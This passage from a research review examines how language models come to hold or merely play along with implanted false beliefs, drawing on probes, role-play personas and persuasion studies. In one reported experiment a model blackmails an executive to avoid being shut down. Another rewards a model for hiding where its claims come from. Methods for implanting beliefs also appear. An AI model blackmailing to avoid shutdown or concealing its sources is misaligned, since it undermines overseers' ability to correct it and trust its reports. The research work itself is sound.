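5. They tested the probe on the remaining subject, and repeated the procedure with a different subject left out each time.

Suppose the subject left out is the Kansas vote. The probe is trained on 19 other implanted falsehoods, then tested on the Kansas claim. If it classifies that claim as false, the model's activations for the claim must still differ from those for true statements in a way the other falsehoods share.

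The 20 implanted true claims control for effects of training that have nothing to do with truth. A model's activations can reveal that it learned something recently, or from synthetic text. If all the implanted claims were false, the probe could identify them from these effects alone. Including true ones means that the probe must rely on a difference between implanted falsehoods and implanted truths.

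The adversarial probe classified the prompted claims and most of the SDF claims as false, but it classified all the after-cutoff SDF claims and three of the five before-cutoff ones as true. When Slocum and colleagues left the implanted true claims out of the training data, the probe identified more of the before-cutoff claims as false, but still often classified two of the five as true. Some of the signs the probe uses to detect SDF claims therefore come from the method rather than from the claims being false.

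As in the behavioural tests, the before-cutoff claims are more informative than the after-cutoff ones, but three out of five is a small sample.

The experiment shows that no direction learned from the other 59 subjects separated the claims that escaped detection from true statements. Slocum and colleagues go further and describe these claims as "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge, meaning that no direction in the activations separates the two. The test doesn't support that stronger claim, because activations in this model have 4,096 dimensions, and some direction will separate almost any small set of statements from the rest. Each claim might still differ from true statements in its own way, or in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

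### Why a distinguishable claim may still be a belief

The adversarial probe detected all the subtle claims implanted by SDF. Yet the 70B models usually applied such claims in related tasks and defended them in debate. Either the models disbelieved the claims but rarely showed it in their behavior, or the probe detected some difference other than disbelief.

Slocum and colleagues looked for this difference with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time. People can often interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The researchers trained a new probe on all 60 subjects and compared its direction with the direction of each feature. They then examined the 20 features with the strongest alignment, positive or negative. These are some of them:

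| The feature responds to | Alignment with the probe's "true" direction |
|---|---|
| False statements about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Descriptions of something as normal or typical | +0.34 |
| Classification labels, especially true and false | +0.33 |
| Cautious or traditional choices | +0.31 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported claims | −0.29 |
| Impossible "what if" scenarios | −0.26 |

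The features for normality and tradition have little to do with truth. They probably reflect the many words for surprise in the synthetic documents, where the generating model kept presenting the false claim as an unexpected discovery. A person may also remember that a fact was surprising and still believe it. The same pipeline produced the documents about true claims, but there was less reason to present those claims as surprising, so the control may not have removed this cue.

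The table also shows that the probe partly relied on features for falsehoods and conspiracy theories, as one would expect if the model still treated some of the claims as untrue. The probe relied on a feature for impossible scenarios too, so the model may represent some implanted claims as hypothetical. The analysis therefore gives a reason not to equate detection with disbelief, but it doesn't rule out disbelief. Because it examines one direction fitted to all the claims together, it can't show which features the probe used to detect any particular claim.

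Even a harmless mark could matter. Slocum and colleagues point out that a capable model that knew about SDF might notice the mark and distrust the claims associated with it.

### How a conversation changes the readings

The prompted models in these experiments had a single system prompt written by someone else. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's internal representations change as a conversation proceeds. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that text in the context alone can change how a model represents true and false statements.

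Most of the experiments used Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions and made sure that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising one of the words. Generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, have the same answer in any conversation. Other questions concerned the subject of one particular conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (conscious experiences). Lampinen and colleagues added each possible answer to each question and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They trained the probe only on generic questions, and summarised its readings with a margin score:

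margin = Σ [s(factual answer) − s(other answer)].

The sum runs over the questions, and s is the probe's output wᵀa + b before σ turns it into a probability. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the other answer scores −3, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin means the probe scores the non-factual answers higher on average than the factual ones.

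The researchers first had a user tell the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. Two scripted exchanges gave examples. The readings for factual and non-factual answers then swapped, even on generic questions, and a probe for ethical judgements reversed in the same way. So the directions that seemed to represent truth and ethics at least partly represented which answer was appropriate in the conversation.

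The standard probe that Slocum and colleagues used may not distinguish true answers from expected ones, because its 200 training statements did not separate the two. It could classify a prompted claim as true because the system prompt had made that claim the expected answer.

Lampinen and colleagues then retrained their probe with the opposite-day versions of the questions included, so that its direction had to follow the facts even when the model's answers didn't. They used it to examine two conversations. One, from earlier research, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. Both conversations were scripts that the researchers put in Gemma's context as if it had written the model's part.

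In both cases, the margin for questions about the subject of the conversation fell below zero, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The model's answers changed in a similar pattern. The table shows the percentage that were factual.

| Questions about | Empty context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
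| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The chakra conversation is the clearer case because the claims in it are plainly false, whereas some philosophers would dispute Lampinen and colleagues' decision to count the model's denial of conscious experiences as factual. In both conversations, the model's representations changed only for the subject under discussion, while those for the generic questions stayed stable. If the conversation had simply reversed the meaning of the probe's direction, as on opposite day, the generic questions would have reversed too.

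The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the probe could reliably distinguish true from false, and persisted through the later layers. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion version. Larger models may therefore be more prone to this kind of change, although the smallest one may just have been worse at following a long conversation. Qwen3 14B, from another model family, also reversed on opposite day, but it answered the questions about consciousness too poorly in an empty context to be useful for the other tests.

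### Whether the model changed its mind or its role

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role, and that its knowledge or "beliefs" had not changed in any more fundamental way. They base this on several variations of the experiment:

- When they repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the representations reversed much as they had with the script.
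- When a script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the side that was speaking.
- When the context contained a science fiction story that the user had asked for, the readings changed much less. One story was about a civilisation inside the sun and another about a language model that becomes conscious.
- When they extended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers, the readings for chakra questions moved much of the way back, but the margin stayed below zero.

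The argument between two models is the best evidence for role-play, because beliefs are stable, and a model that changed its view of its own consciousness with every message would hardly have a belief about it. The other variations are weaker evidence because a real change in belief could also explain their results. A script could change a reader's mind as effectively as a conversation the reader took part in. A story would have little effect on a model's real beliefs, because fiction is poor evidence about the world. A model that believed what it had said about chakras might well reconsider after being given a list of its mistakes.

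The argument also shows only that these representations can follow a role, not that they did so in the one-sided conversations. But both of those conversations involved role-play or manipulation from the start, and neither was an attempt to persuade the model with evidence. They are better evidence that conversation can affect a model's internal representations than that it can give the model a lasting belief. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test any fine-tuned models, so their study can't show whether a trained belief would have been more stable in the same conversations.

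It is also uncertain what the activations do. The researchers read them after the model had answered, so those activations can't have caused the answer. In a separate experiment, they found a direction in the activations just before the answer that made "yes" more likely, and pushed the model along it. With no earlier conversation, the push made "yes" more likely on the chakra questions, but after the chakra conversation it made "no" more likely. For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation. A direction found in one context may therefore have a different effect in another, and testing it in one long conversation doesn't guarantee that it will work in the next.

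Methods that need no labelled examples don't avoid the problem. Lampinen and colleagues tried one that searches for a direction in the activations along which the two answers to a yes-or-no question get consistent, opposite scores. After a long conversation, it often did worse than chance even on generic questions. Sutradhar and Roger used a different existing method, the Jacobian lens, to translate activations into words.

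### Whether the model can still tell what is real

A false claim might also register as true because training has made the model more credulous in general. Sutradhar and Roger observed this side effect of SDF. They used a test that Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) developed in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, which examines the problem in more detail.

The test asks, for example, "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and compares the probabilities of the two possible endings. For each person, place or thing e, the average over several wordings and system prompts gives b(e), the model's belief that e is real. Reality separation is then

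separation = (average b for real things) − (average b for invented things).

It is 1 if the model distinguishes them perfectly and 0 if the model can't distinguish them at all. Nutter and colleagues use "reality drift" to mean the separation a model loses in training. Their list has 50 real entries (such as penicillin), 49 from well-known fiction, and 47 that they made up (such as a company called Orrenhaus Labs). The training documents mention none of these.

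The researchers compared ordinary SDF, which trains a model that has already learned to converse, with a method they call grafting. In grafting, they train the original pretrained model on the synthetic documents, then add the resulting change in its weights to the conversational version of the same model. The table gives the separation between real and made-up things, multiplied by 100. The first two rows give averages over four hidden behaviours, such as self-promotion, that the documents attributed to an AI system. The last row gives averages over five false claims about the world that the documents supported.

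| Model and documents | Before training | After ordinary SDF | After grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, hidden behaviours | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, hidden behaviours | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, false facts | 87.3 | 67.4 | 80.5 |

After ordinary SDF on the hidden behaviours, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53 percent chance of being real, up from 3 percent. Training on false facts, which are closer to what Slocum and colleagues implanted, did much less damage. This may be because the documents on hidden behaviours were about an invented AI company and its product, so they taught the model to treat unfamiliar names as real.

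These probabilities exaggerate the confusion about famous fiction. When Nutter and colleagues let the Qwen models finish the sentence freely and had a judge read the completions, the average belief in fictional things after ordinary SDF was 30 percent, compared with 53 percent when they used the probabilities. For made-up things, the two methods gave nearly the same result, 58 and 60 percent.

Truth probes also showed damage. Nutter and colleagues fitted probes to the unaltered models and applied them unchanged after training. In Qwen3-14B, the probes' accuracy at ranking real things above invented ones fell from 84 to 65 percent after ordinary SDF and to 75 percent after grafting. The model's answers to questions suggested that it had begun to believe in made-up things, but the probes scored real things as less real than before. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the probes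 fitting the trained model less well, and not from damage to the model's knowledge. Slocum and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training their standard probe on the activations of the edited model.

There are two reasons to think that credulity doesn't explain most of the SDF models' apparent belief. First, Nutter and colleagues found that putting a masked tag at the start of each document, as Slocum and colleagues did, largely removed reality drift, although it also weakened the behaviour they were trying to install. Second, a merely credulous model should believe an opponent in a debate as readily as a training document, but the SDF models usually argued back. Credulity is a more plausible explanation when a model fails to find the falsehood in a text, or when a probe classifies an implanted claim as true.

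A model can also acquire a false belief with little loss of reality separation. In the false-facts experiment, grafting produced a belief rate of 82 percent and a separation of 80.5. Ordinary SDF produced a belief rate of 93 percent, but when Nutter and colleagues stopped it early, at a belief rate of 84 percent, separation was only 60.3. Sutradhar and Roger's prompt-conditioned SDF models also kept most of their reality separation.

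The timing of the training seems to matter most. Nutter and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents before teaching it to converse and follow instructions. It believed in the invented company and its product as firmly as the models trained by ordinary SDF or grafting did, but its belief in unrelated made-up things was only 5 percentage points higher than in a comparison model not trained on the documents.

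## Telling belief from playing along

A model can give a false answer because it believes the claim or because it is playing along with a request. Experiments on pretence and role-play don't support a simple division in which trained models believe and prompted models play along, though the results so far might suggest one. Some kinds of training teach a model only to play along, and one kind makes a model treat what a prompt says much more like something it knows.

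### A model with instructions to pretend

Slocum and colleagues compared their SDF models with a model they knew was pretending. They put the false universe context in the unaltered Llama model's system prompt, said it was false, and told the model to answer every question as if it were true. The model scored high for belief on open and multiple-choice questions, but low when it was also told to scrutinise its own reasoning. Similar instructions had only slightly lowered belief in the SDF models.

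This result separates the two models, but it doesn't isolate pretence, because a reader who sincerely but weakly accepted a claim would also drop it when told to be sceptical. A second test isolates pretence better by giving the model a reason to stop pretending without casting doubt on the claim. Slocum and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a false answer would cause real harm. Suppose a patient in Kansas asks how many weeks she has to arrange an abortion. A model that believes the true result of the 2022 vote, and has learned to avoid harming users, has a good reason to drop the false story. A model that believes in the six-week ban has no such reason, since warning her about it would seem helpful.

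In these scenarios, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF models did for subtle and before-cutoff claims. This is good evidence that SDF does not merely teach a model to pretend, at least for these kinds of claims. The most useful addition would be a model given a persuasive system prompt but no instruction to pretend. If it also kept giving the false answer when that answer could hurt someone, its tendency to abandon the claim under scrutiny would look more like a loosely held belief than pretense.

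### Training that teaches pretence

Training a claim into the weights doesn't guarantee belief either. Notices that the training documents were false had weakened belief only in egregious claims, so Slocum and colleagues tried to make the notices harder to overlook. One version labeled the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". They also trained models on synthetic conversations with a notice at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. In both cases, only belief in egregious claims fell.

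An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. Slocum and colleagues began each training conversation with a system prompt containing the universe context, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to act as if it were true. The assistant's replies followed this instruction. The researchers removed the system prompt before testing.

| Training text | Belief after training |
|---|---|
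| Documents with a notice that they are false | Weaker for egregious claims, otherwise little changed |
| Conversations with such a notice | Weaker for egregious claims, otherwise little changed |
| Documents with an instruction to pretend | None for egregious claims, and much lower scores on Context Comparison |
| Conversations with an instruction to pretend | None for any class |

Slocum and colleagues suggest that training on the conversations changed only the part of the model that handles role-play and left its usual truthful character unchanged. They did not look for such a part in the activations.

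Another possible explanation is that the model could predict the assistant's answers by copying from the system prompt, which already contained the false story. Training changes the weights only to the extent that the model's predictions are wrong, so there may have been little left to learn about the claim. Copying can't explain everything, because one of the notices on the documents also summarised the false story, and belief formed anyway. Training on the same conversations with a system prompt that presented the story as true would help to decide between the explanations. If belief still failed to form, copying would be the more likely cause.

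Under either explanation, a model can learn to produce false statements in one setting without asserting them in another. To find out whether training has changed a belief, an evaluator therefore has to test the model without the cues that accompanied the training text.

### Fifteen historical personas

A role can also come with its own beliefs. For example, a model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 should deny knowing about DNA and accept ideas that later science abandoned. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses such characters to compare several methods of changing what a model asserts. The characters are ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer.

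For each persona, they generated 120 false statements that the person would probably have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. They also generated 120 false ones on similar subjects that the person would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a general willingness to assert falsehoods can't explain a difference between them.

The study covers five methods:

| Method | What the researchers did |
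|---|---|
| System prompt | Described the character's identity, era, way of speaking and limits of knowledge |
| In-context examples | Put up to 32 questions and first-person answers about the character's life in the context, without giving the name |
| Persona fine-tuning | Trained the model on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character |
| Open Character Training | Wrote a short "constitution" describing the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fit it over its own usual answers, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself |
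| Emergent misalignment | Trained the model on bad medical advice, which also made it misbehave on unrelated subjects |

Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour far beyond that subject, serves as a comparison without a historical character. The effect was modest in Llama 3.3 70B, where the share of misaligned answers to a set of open questions rose from 0 to 6 percent. The researchers kept the persona's system prompt in place when they tested models trained with persona fine-tuning or Open Character Training, so these two methods combine training with prompting.

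The models took on their roles, though with mixed success when given in-context examples. When the researchers asked Llama for details such as its name, birthplace and occupation, it answered in character 100 percent of the time with the system prompt and 98 percent after persona fine-tuning. With 32 in-context examples, it did so 50 percent of the time on average, with rates of 80 to 100 percent for some famous characters and zero for some obscure ones.

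### How far the personas changed the model

To measure internal change, the researchers trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements. A probe's raw scores can shift when the format of the text changes, so they rescaled them. If m_F and m_T are the average scores of known false and known true statements, a statement with raw score s gets

c = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F).

A typical false statement has a c of 0, and a typical true one has a c of 1. The lift is the change in c that a method produces, so a lift of 0.05 means that the statements' scores moved a twentieth of the way from false to true. For methods that change the weights, the researchers trained a new probe on each altered model.

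They also ran two behavioural tests. In both, they wrote a false claim into the model's first answer, as if the model had made it. In the first, which gives the defend rate, the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, the user asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim, and a judge decided whether the model's reply was consistent with it. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

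| Method | Probe lift | Defend rate | Consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning changed the weights and produced a convincing character, but barely moved the internal reading. The models defended true statements from the character's era 65 percent of the time, so they were able to hold a position. But they often took back a false claim while staying in character, for example by giving up the aether while still speaking as Darwin.

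For prompting and in-context examples on Llama, the paper shows the lift only in a chart and describes the internal change as small. The numbers it prints compare how the probe's raw scores changed for false statements the character would have accepted and for other false statements. The gap favoured the statements the character would have accepted by 0.86 with the system prompt, 0.46 with 32 in-context examples and 0.93 with persona fine-tuning. These gaps don't mean that the model came to represent the character's beliefs as true. In one layer, the system prompt lowered the scores of both sets, by 0.91 for statements the character would have accepted and by 1.88 for the others, so the gap came from the first set falling less.

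Qwen3 8B allows a more direct comparison. On the scale from 0 to 1, the gap was only 0.03 for both prompting and in-context examples, and 0.09 for persona fine-tuning. Defend rates were also lower for prompting and in-context examples than for persona fine-tuning. By these measures, a model given a persona in the prompt is playing along, and putting 300 training examples in the context changes little.

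Some of the effect of the in-context examples didn't depend on the character. When the researchers gave Llama biographical details from a mixture of other personas, the gap was still 0.67 in the layer they used for this test, compared with 0.88 for the matching details. Passages from Wikipedia produced a gap of 0.33. On Qwen3 8B, only the matching details produced a positive gap.

### Whether deeper training produced belief

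Open Character Training went further in both of the ways one would expect if a model's worldview had changed. Models trained this way defended the character's false beliefs, and they denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the unaltered model did. Prompting, in-context examples and persona fine-tuning did not specifically lower the probe's scores for truths that the character's era had rejected.

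The lift of 0.12 is less certain than the behaviour. It is the gap between the two sets of false statements in layer 30, and the researchers found that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat text in that part of the network. In layer 56, where the probe worked well, the gap was 0.20, compared with −0.03 for persona fine-tuning. But it fell to 0.04 with the unaltered model's probe and scale, and rose to 0.39 with the same probe direction and a scale recalibrated on the trained model. The evidence for some internal change is fairly good, but the measured size of the change depends heavily on the method used.

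The figures for emergent misalignment don't all concern the same statements. The lift of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the two behavioural rates cover 13 categories, including ordinary facts. The misaligned models defended falsehoods at high rates in every category, even the one with statements such as "Paris is the capital of Germany", where the lift was only 0.01. A model can therefore have a high defend rate without any sign in the probe that it has come to represent the claim as true.

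The misaligned Llama model defended true statements 35 percent of the time and false ones 56 percent of the time, so stubbornness alone doesn't explain this either. Training on bad advice may have taught it to favour wrong answers, which would lead it both to defend false statements and to abandon true ones. The consistency test has a similar weakness. The false claim was already in the conversation as the model's own statement, so a consistent reply may show only that the model was matching what it appeared to have said.

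Emergent misalignment produced larger effects even when the researchers matched the amount of training. They trained Llama on 7,049 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace, the same number of examples they had used for bad medical advice, with the same settings. On this version of the test, the lift was 0.17 for the character and 0.44 for the misaligned model. The defend rates were 3 percent for the character and 46 percent for the misaligned model.

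After persona fine-tuning, the model was somewhat more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores. It defended about 7 percent of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27 percent of those scoring one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak (r = 0.21) but positive for 14 of the 15 personas. The misaligned model's statements showed no such relationship within a category. Probe scores therefore give some help in interpreting how often the model defends a persona's statements, but neither measure can replace the other.

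### Why a conversation can move a probe when a persona does not

The small effect of persona prompts seems to conflict with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a conversation can reverse a model's representations of factual and non-factual answers. In both cases, only the context changed, not the weights.

The most likely explanation is what the context was about. Lampinen and colleagues found reversals only on the subject of the conversation, while readings for general questions stayed roughly the same. A persona prompt describes who Darwin was and what he could have known. It contains no argument for the aether, or for most of the other 119 false statements in the set, so these statements have more in common with the general questions. The standard probe results from Slocum and colleagues also fit this explanation. Their prompts contained arguments for the specific claim being tested,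 and the probe classified most of these claims as true.

A difference in where the researchers read the models' activations is a less likely cause. Lampinen and colleagues read them at the model's own answer, while *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* mainly reports readings from statements in the user's message. That paper also tested statements placed in the model's turn, and the results did not change significantly.

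A direct test would be to have the Darwin persona argue for the aether over many turns, then compare the readings for the aether with those for another Victorian error that nobody had mentioned. If only the aether readings moved towards true, discussing the claim would affect the readings more than playing the role.

Both groups conclude that their models were playing a role, although one saw large changes in the readings and the other saw small ones. Both conclusions can be right. If the answers change but the readings don't, the model has probably kept its earlier belief. If the readings change too, they may reflect the role, as they did when Lampinen and colleagues had a model argue both sides of a question. Unchanged readings are therefore stronger evidence against a new belief than changed readings are for one.

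### Teaching a model to treat its prompt as knowledge

Prompt-conditioned SDF trains one model on documents about many facts, with each fact in a tagged prompt. It is meant to make the model treat a claim in its prompt the same way as one it already knows. Sutradhar and Roger take a model naming its source as the main sign that it is playing along. When an unaltered Qwen3-8B goes along with a tagged claim, it nearly always names the source, with phrases such as "the provided facts state".

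After training on 10,000 facts, the model used a new claim without mentioning the prompt in 86 percent of answers, up from 9 percent before training. Each tenfold increase in the number of facts raised this share by roughly the same amount. Because the test claims did not appear in the training data, the model must have learned something general about how to use the tag.

The model also had to learn when to use the tag. Documents made up 94 percent of the main training set of about 527,000 examples, and the rest were chat examples. Many of these were ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, paired with the unaltered model's answers. Without such examples, the falsehoods leaked into answers at a rate of 0.56 even when the prompt had no tag, compared with 0.10 for ordinary SDF models. Sutradhar and Roger also included documents about true facts, so that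 the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign that its contents were false.

The skill carried over to claims from other sources, though less well, especially after training on few facts. Sutradhar and Roger took 25 claims from each of two public datasets. One contains statements that people wrote and that Wikipedia contradicts, and the other contains altered facts about well-known people and things, such as that the actor Akshay Kumar is a haiku poet. After training on 100 facts, about 16 percent of answers used these claims without naming the prompt, compared with about 54 percent on the same tests for claims from their own generator. After training on 4,000 facts, the figures were about 60 and 76 percent. When Sutradhar and Roger rewrote a claim as a news article or policy document and put that in the tag, the share of such answers fell from 77 to about 40 percent.

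After similar training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B used the tagged claim in about 90 percent of answers, but at most 20 percent did so without mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that the larger model was mostly following the tag. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that the 86 percent figure may not hold for more capable models.

When challenged, even the small model gave up tagged claims more often than ordinary SDF models gave up theirs, but far less often than the unaltered model did. Prompt-conditioned training therefore falls between ordinary prompting and SDF.

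### The Jacobian lens

A model can leave out its source without believing the claim, so Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief in the activations. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations from the middle of a network into words the model is inclined to produce. For the activations h at layer l, the lens calculates

word scores = U · norm(J_l h).

The matrix J_l approximates how a change in layer l affects the last layer. The model's final normalisation and the matrix U then turn the result into a score for every token. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". They also counted Chinese words with these meanings, because Qwen's activations often decode to Chinese words.

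The table gives the average count at the end of the tag, the first point at which a model has read the whole claim.

| Model | Claim in the tag | Words for falsity among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | False | 0.534 |
| Unaltered | True | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false claim from its training | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | False claims from other models' training | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
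| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

In the prompt-conditioned model, false claims in the tag produced almost no more of these words than true claims did. Readings taken during the model's answers showed a similar pattern. Fitting a new lens to each trained model did not change the result, so a mismatch between the original lens and the altered weights is unlikely to explain it.

The effect was partly specific to the tag. When Sutradhar and Roger put simple false statements in the system prompt without a tag, the count was 1.74 in the unaltered model and a little over 0.3 in the trained models. When the statements were inside the tag, the count was 1.46 in the unaltered model and at most 0.01 in the trained ones. So training made the models less likely to mark false statements in the system prompt as false even without the tag, and with the tag they almost never did.

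This is better evidence than the missing citations, because nobody trained the models to lower the count. But an absence of words for falsity doesn't establish belief. The model had learned that confident text supporting the claim follows the tag, and when it is about to write such text, the word "false" may be less likely to show up in the lens even if the model represents the claim as false. A useful control would be to instruct an unaltered model to write a story in which the claim is true. If the words for falsity disappeared there too, the lens would be detecting the model's commitment to the task rather than belief.

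The lens also did not show which claims the prompt-conditioned model would keep under pressure. The correlation between a claim's count and how often the model defended it was 0.03, though the counts may have been too low and too similar to reveal a relationship.

### Rewarding a model for not naming the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger then trained the prompt-conditioned model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An answer scored 1 if it treated the tagged claim as true and never named the tag or the system prompt as the claim's source, even in the written reasoning before the answer, and 0 otherwise.

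This raised the belief rate, and on some tests the model matched ordinary SDF. But the reward was almost identical to the measure, so a model could earn it either by coming to treat the claim as knowledge or by still playing along but no longer saying where the claim came from. Citing the prompt used to show that the model was playing along, so after this training the lack of a citation is much weaker evidence of belief.

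Earlier attempts show that a high score can be misleading. In one, the reward gave some credit for indirect references to the prompt. The model then went along with the claim in 95 percent of cases, but when asked directly about new claims, it cited the prompt in 78 to 93 percent of the answers that accepted them. In another attempt, with a higher learning rate, the model reached a belief rate of 100 percent, but it had almost stopped writing out its reasoning, so there was little text in which it might have named its source.

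The model improved less on tests that depend less on citation. The share of claims it still asserted after two objections rose from 47 to 55 percent, and its scores fell slightly on questions that took the true fact for granted. The final training may therefore have changed how the model talked about its source more than how firmly it held the claim. But the remaining differences in the lens had some connection to behaviour, since after this training the model was less likely to keep asserting a claim through the objections when the lens showed more words for falsity (a correlation of −0.37).

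### How training limits what a prompt can do

The unaltered and prompt-conditioned models received the same sentence in the same tag, so they behaved differently because of what each had learned to do with such text. Assistants learn to treat a system prompt largely as instructions, so it makes sense that they go along with a claim there and say where they got it. A persona prompt is similarly a request to play a role. The weak results for ordinary prompting are therefore due partly to the kind of prompt and partly to the model.

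The extra depth from prompt-conditioned SDF required hundreds of thousands of training examples, and the claim itself was usually a single sentence with no argument for it. The method's success therefore doesn't show that a more persuasive text would have worked on the unaltered model. Developers can make a model more receptive to a certain kind of prompt, but a user who only writes in the conversation has to work with the receptiveness the model already has.

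It is also unclear whether the method works for claims about the model's own situation, which matter most for safety tests. Sutradhar and Roger put Qwen3.6-27B, after both stages of training, in a simulated company where it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. In some runs, they told it that the mailbox was real and in live use. The model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs with this statement in the tag, 13 with it in the system prompt, 20 with it in the user's message and 13 without it. These differences show no clear effect of the tag.

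Sutradhar and Roger also gave the model the goal of putting practical results ahead of ethical concerns. The model resorted to blackmail in 23 of 60 runs when the system prompt gave the goal as an instruction, in 14 when the tag stated it as a fact about the assistant, and in 11 when the model had no goal. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that the model treated the tagged sentence as information and the system prompt as an order. They do not claim that the model believed the tag's description of its situation, since its behaviour could not show whether it believed the description or was going along with it.

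## Extending the comparison from facts to values

Slocum and colleagues did not test normative beliefs, which are beliefs about what is right or good. Other researchers have since changed models' values through conversation and through training, but in separate studies with different tests.

### What changes when the claim is a value

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about dilemmas. In one, a city must decide whether to let a group of artists hold a loud protest against surveillance in a public square. The artists have a general permit, but a backlog at city hall has delayed the separate permits for loudspeakers and projections. Residents have complained about noise, and officials warn of crowding near a bus lane.

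When the prompted model in the Kansas experiment dropped the false result, it stated the real vote share, which showed that it still had the correct figure all along. A model that drops a view about the artists has no such fact to recover. It can only return to its usual view, which may look the same as agreeing with the last speaker. Researchers therefore have to measure the model's usual view in advance.

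Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, give some reason to expect that models have a usual view. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with a survey of about 95,000 people. Individual answers varied from run to run around a stable centre, and many models showed less variety than any national group in the survey. They also report that a prompt can easily shift some values, while others resist instructions and shift only when the weights are changed.

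Scrutiny also works differently for values. If a researcher asks a model what is false in a text about the Kansas vote, there is a correct answer. But thoughtful people disagree about the artists, so a model that changes its mind after a good objection may be reasoning well. A fairer test is whether the model gives up a new value more easily than an original one when the objections are equally good.

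The same problem affects probes. Training a probe for moral judgements requires examples labelled right and wrong, and those labels reflect somebody's moral opinions. The probe may also detect which answer is expected in the conversation, as Lampinen and colleagues' probe for ethical judgements did on "opposite day".

A model's actions matter more when testing its values than when testing its factual beliefs. A false belief about Kansas affects what a model does through goals it already has, such as helping a patient, whereas a value helps determine the goals themselves. If a model says that free expression matters more than permits but then, acting as a city official, stops a performance that lacks a permit, its statement is weak evidence that it holds that value. Most models would also endorse both free expression and public safety, so finding out which one a model gives more weight requires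 a case where it has to choose between them.

Finally, a moral verdict can change when no value has changed. If someone tells the model that there is a hospital next to the square, it may now favour stopping the performance, even though its principles are the same. An experiment that counts changed verdicts would record this as a change of values.

### How far ten rounds of conversation move a model

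Geng and colleagues asked a model a question, had it discuss the subject with another model for ten rounds, and then asked the question again with the discussion still in its context. Some discussions were debates, in which each model defended its own side. In others, only one model tried to persuade the other, using one of five techniques: information, appeals to values, social norms, empathy, or the views of respected people.

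Each pair of models discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, three times each. The researchers picked questions on which models disagreed. The dilemmas drew on 39 principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. The safety queries were potentially harmful requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused.

They measured stated belief by making the model choose between two opposing statements. To measure behaviour on a dilemma, they asked the model what it would decide as the person responsible, such as a city official. Another model then judged which side the decision favoured. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed. The persuasion figures are for the information technique.

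| Model | Stated belief, debate | Stated belief, persuasion | Behaviour, debate | Behaviour, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 40.0 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 23.9 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 17.8 | 19.4 |

With the other four techniques, GPT-5 changed 61 to 66 percent of its stated beliefs. The information technique may have worked best because it gave the model new facts. If so, some of the changed verdicts may not reflect changed values. Claude Sonnet 4 changed less, partly because it often refused the safety queries and persuaded the other model that they were harmful.

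A forced choice can make a small change look large, because a model that moves from slightly in favour to slightly against gives the opposite answer. Geng and colleagues therefore also asked for ratings from 0 to 100 and calculated

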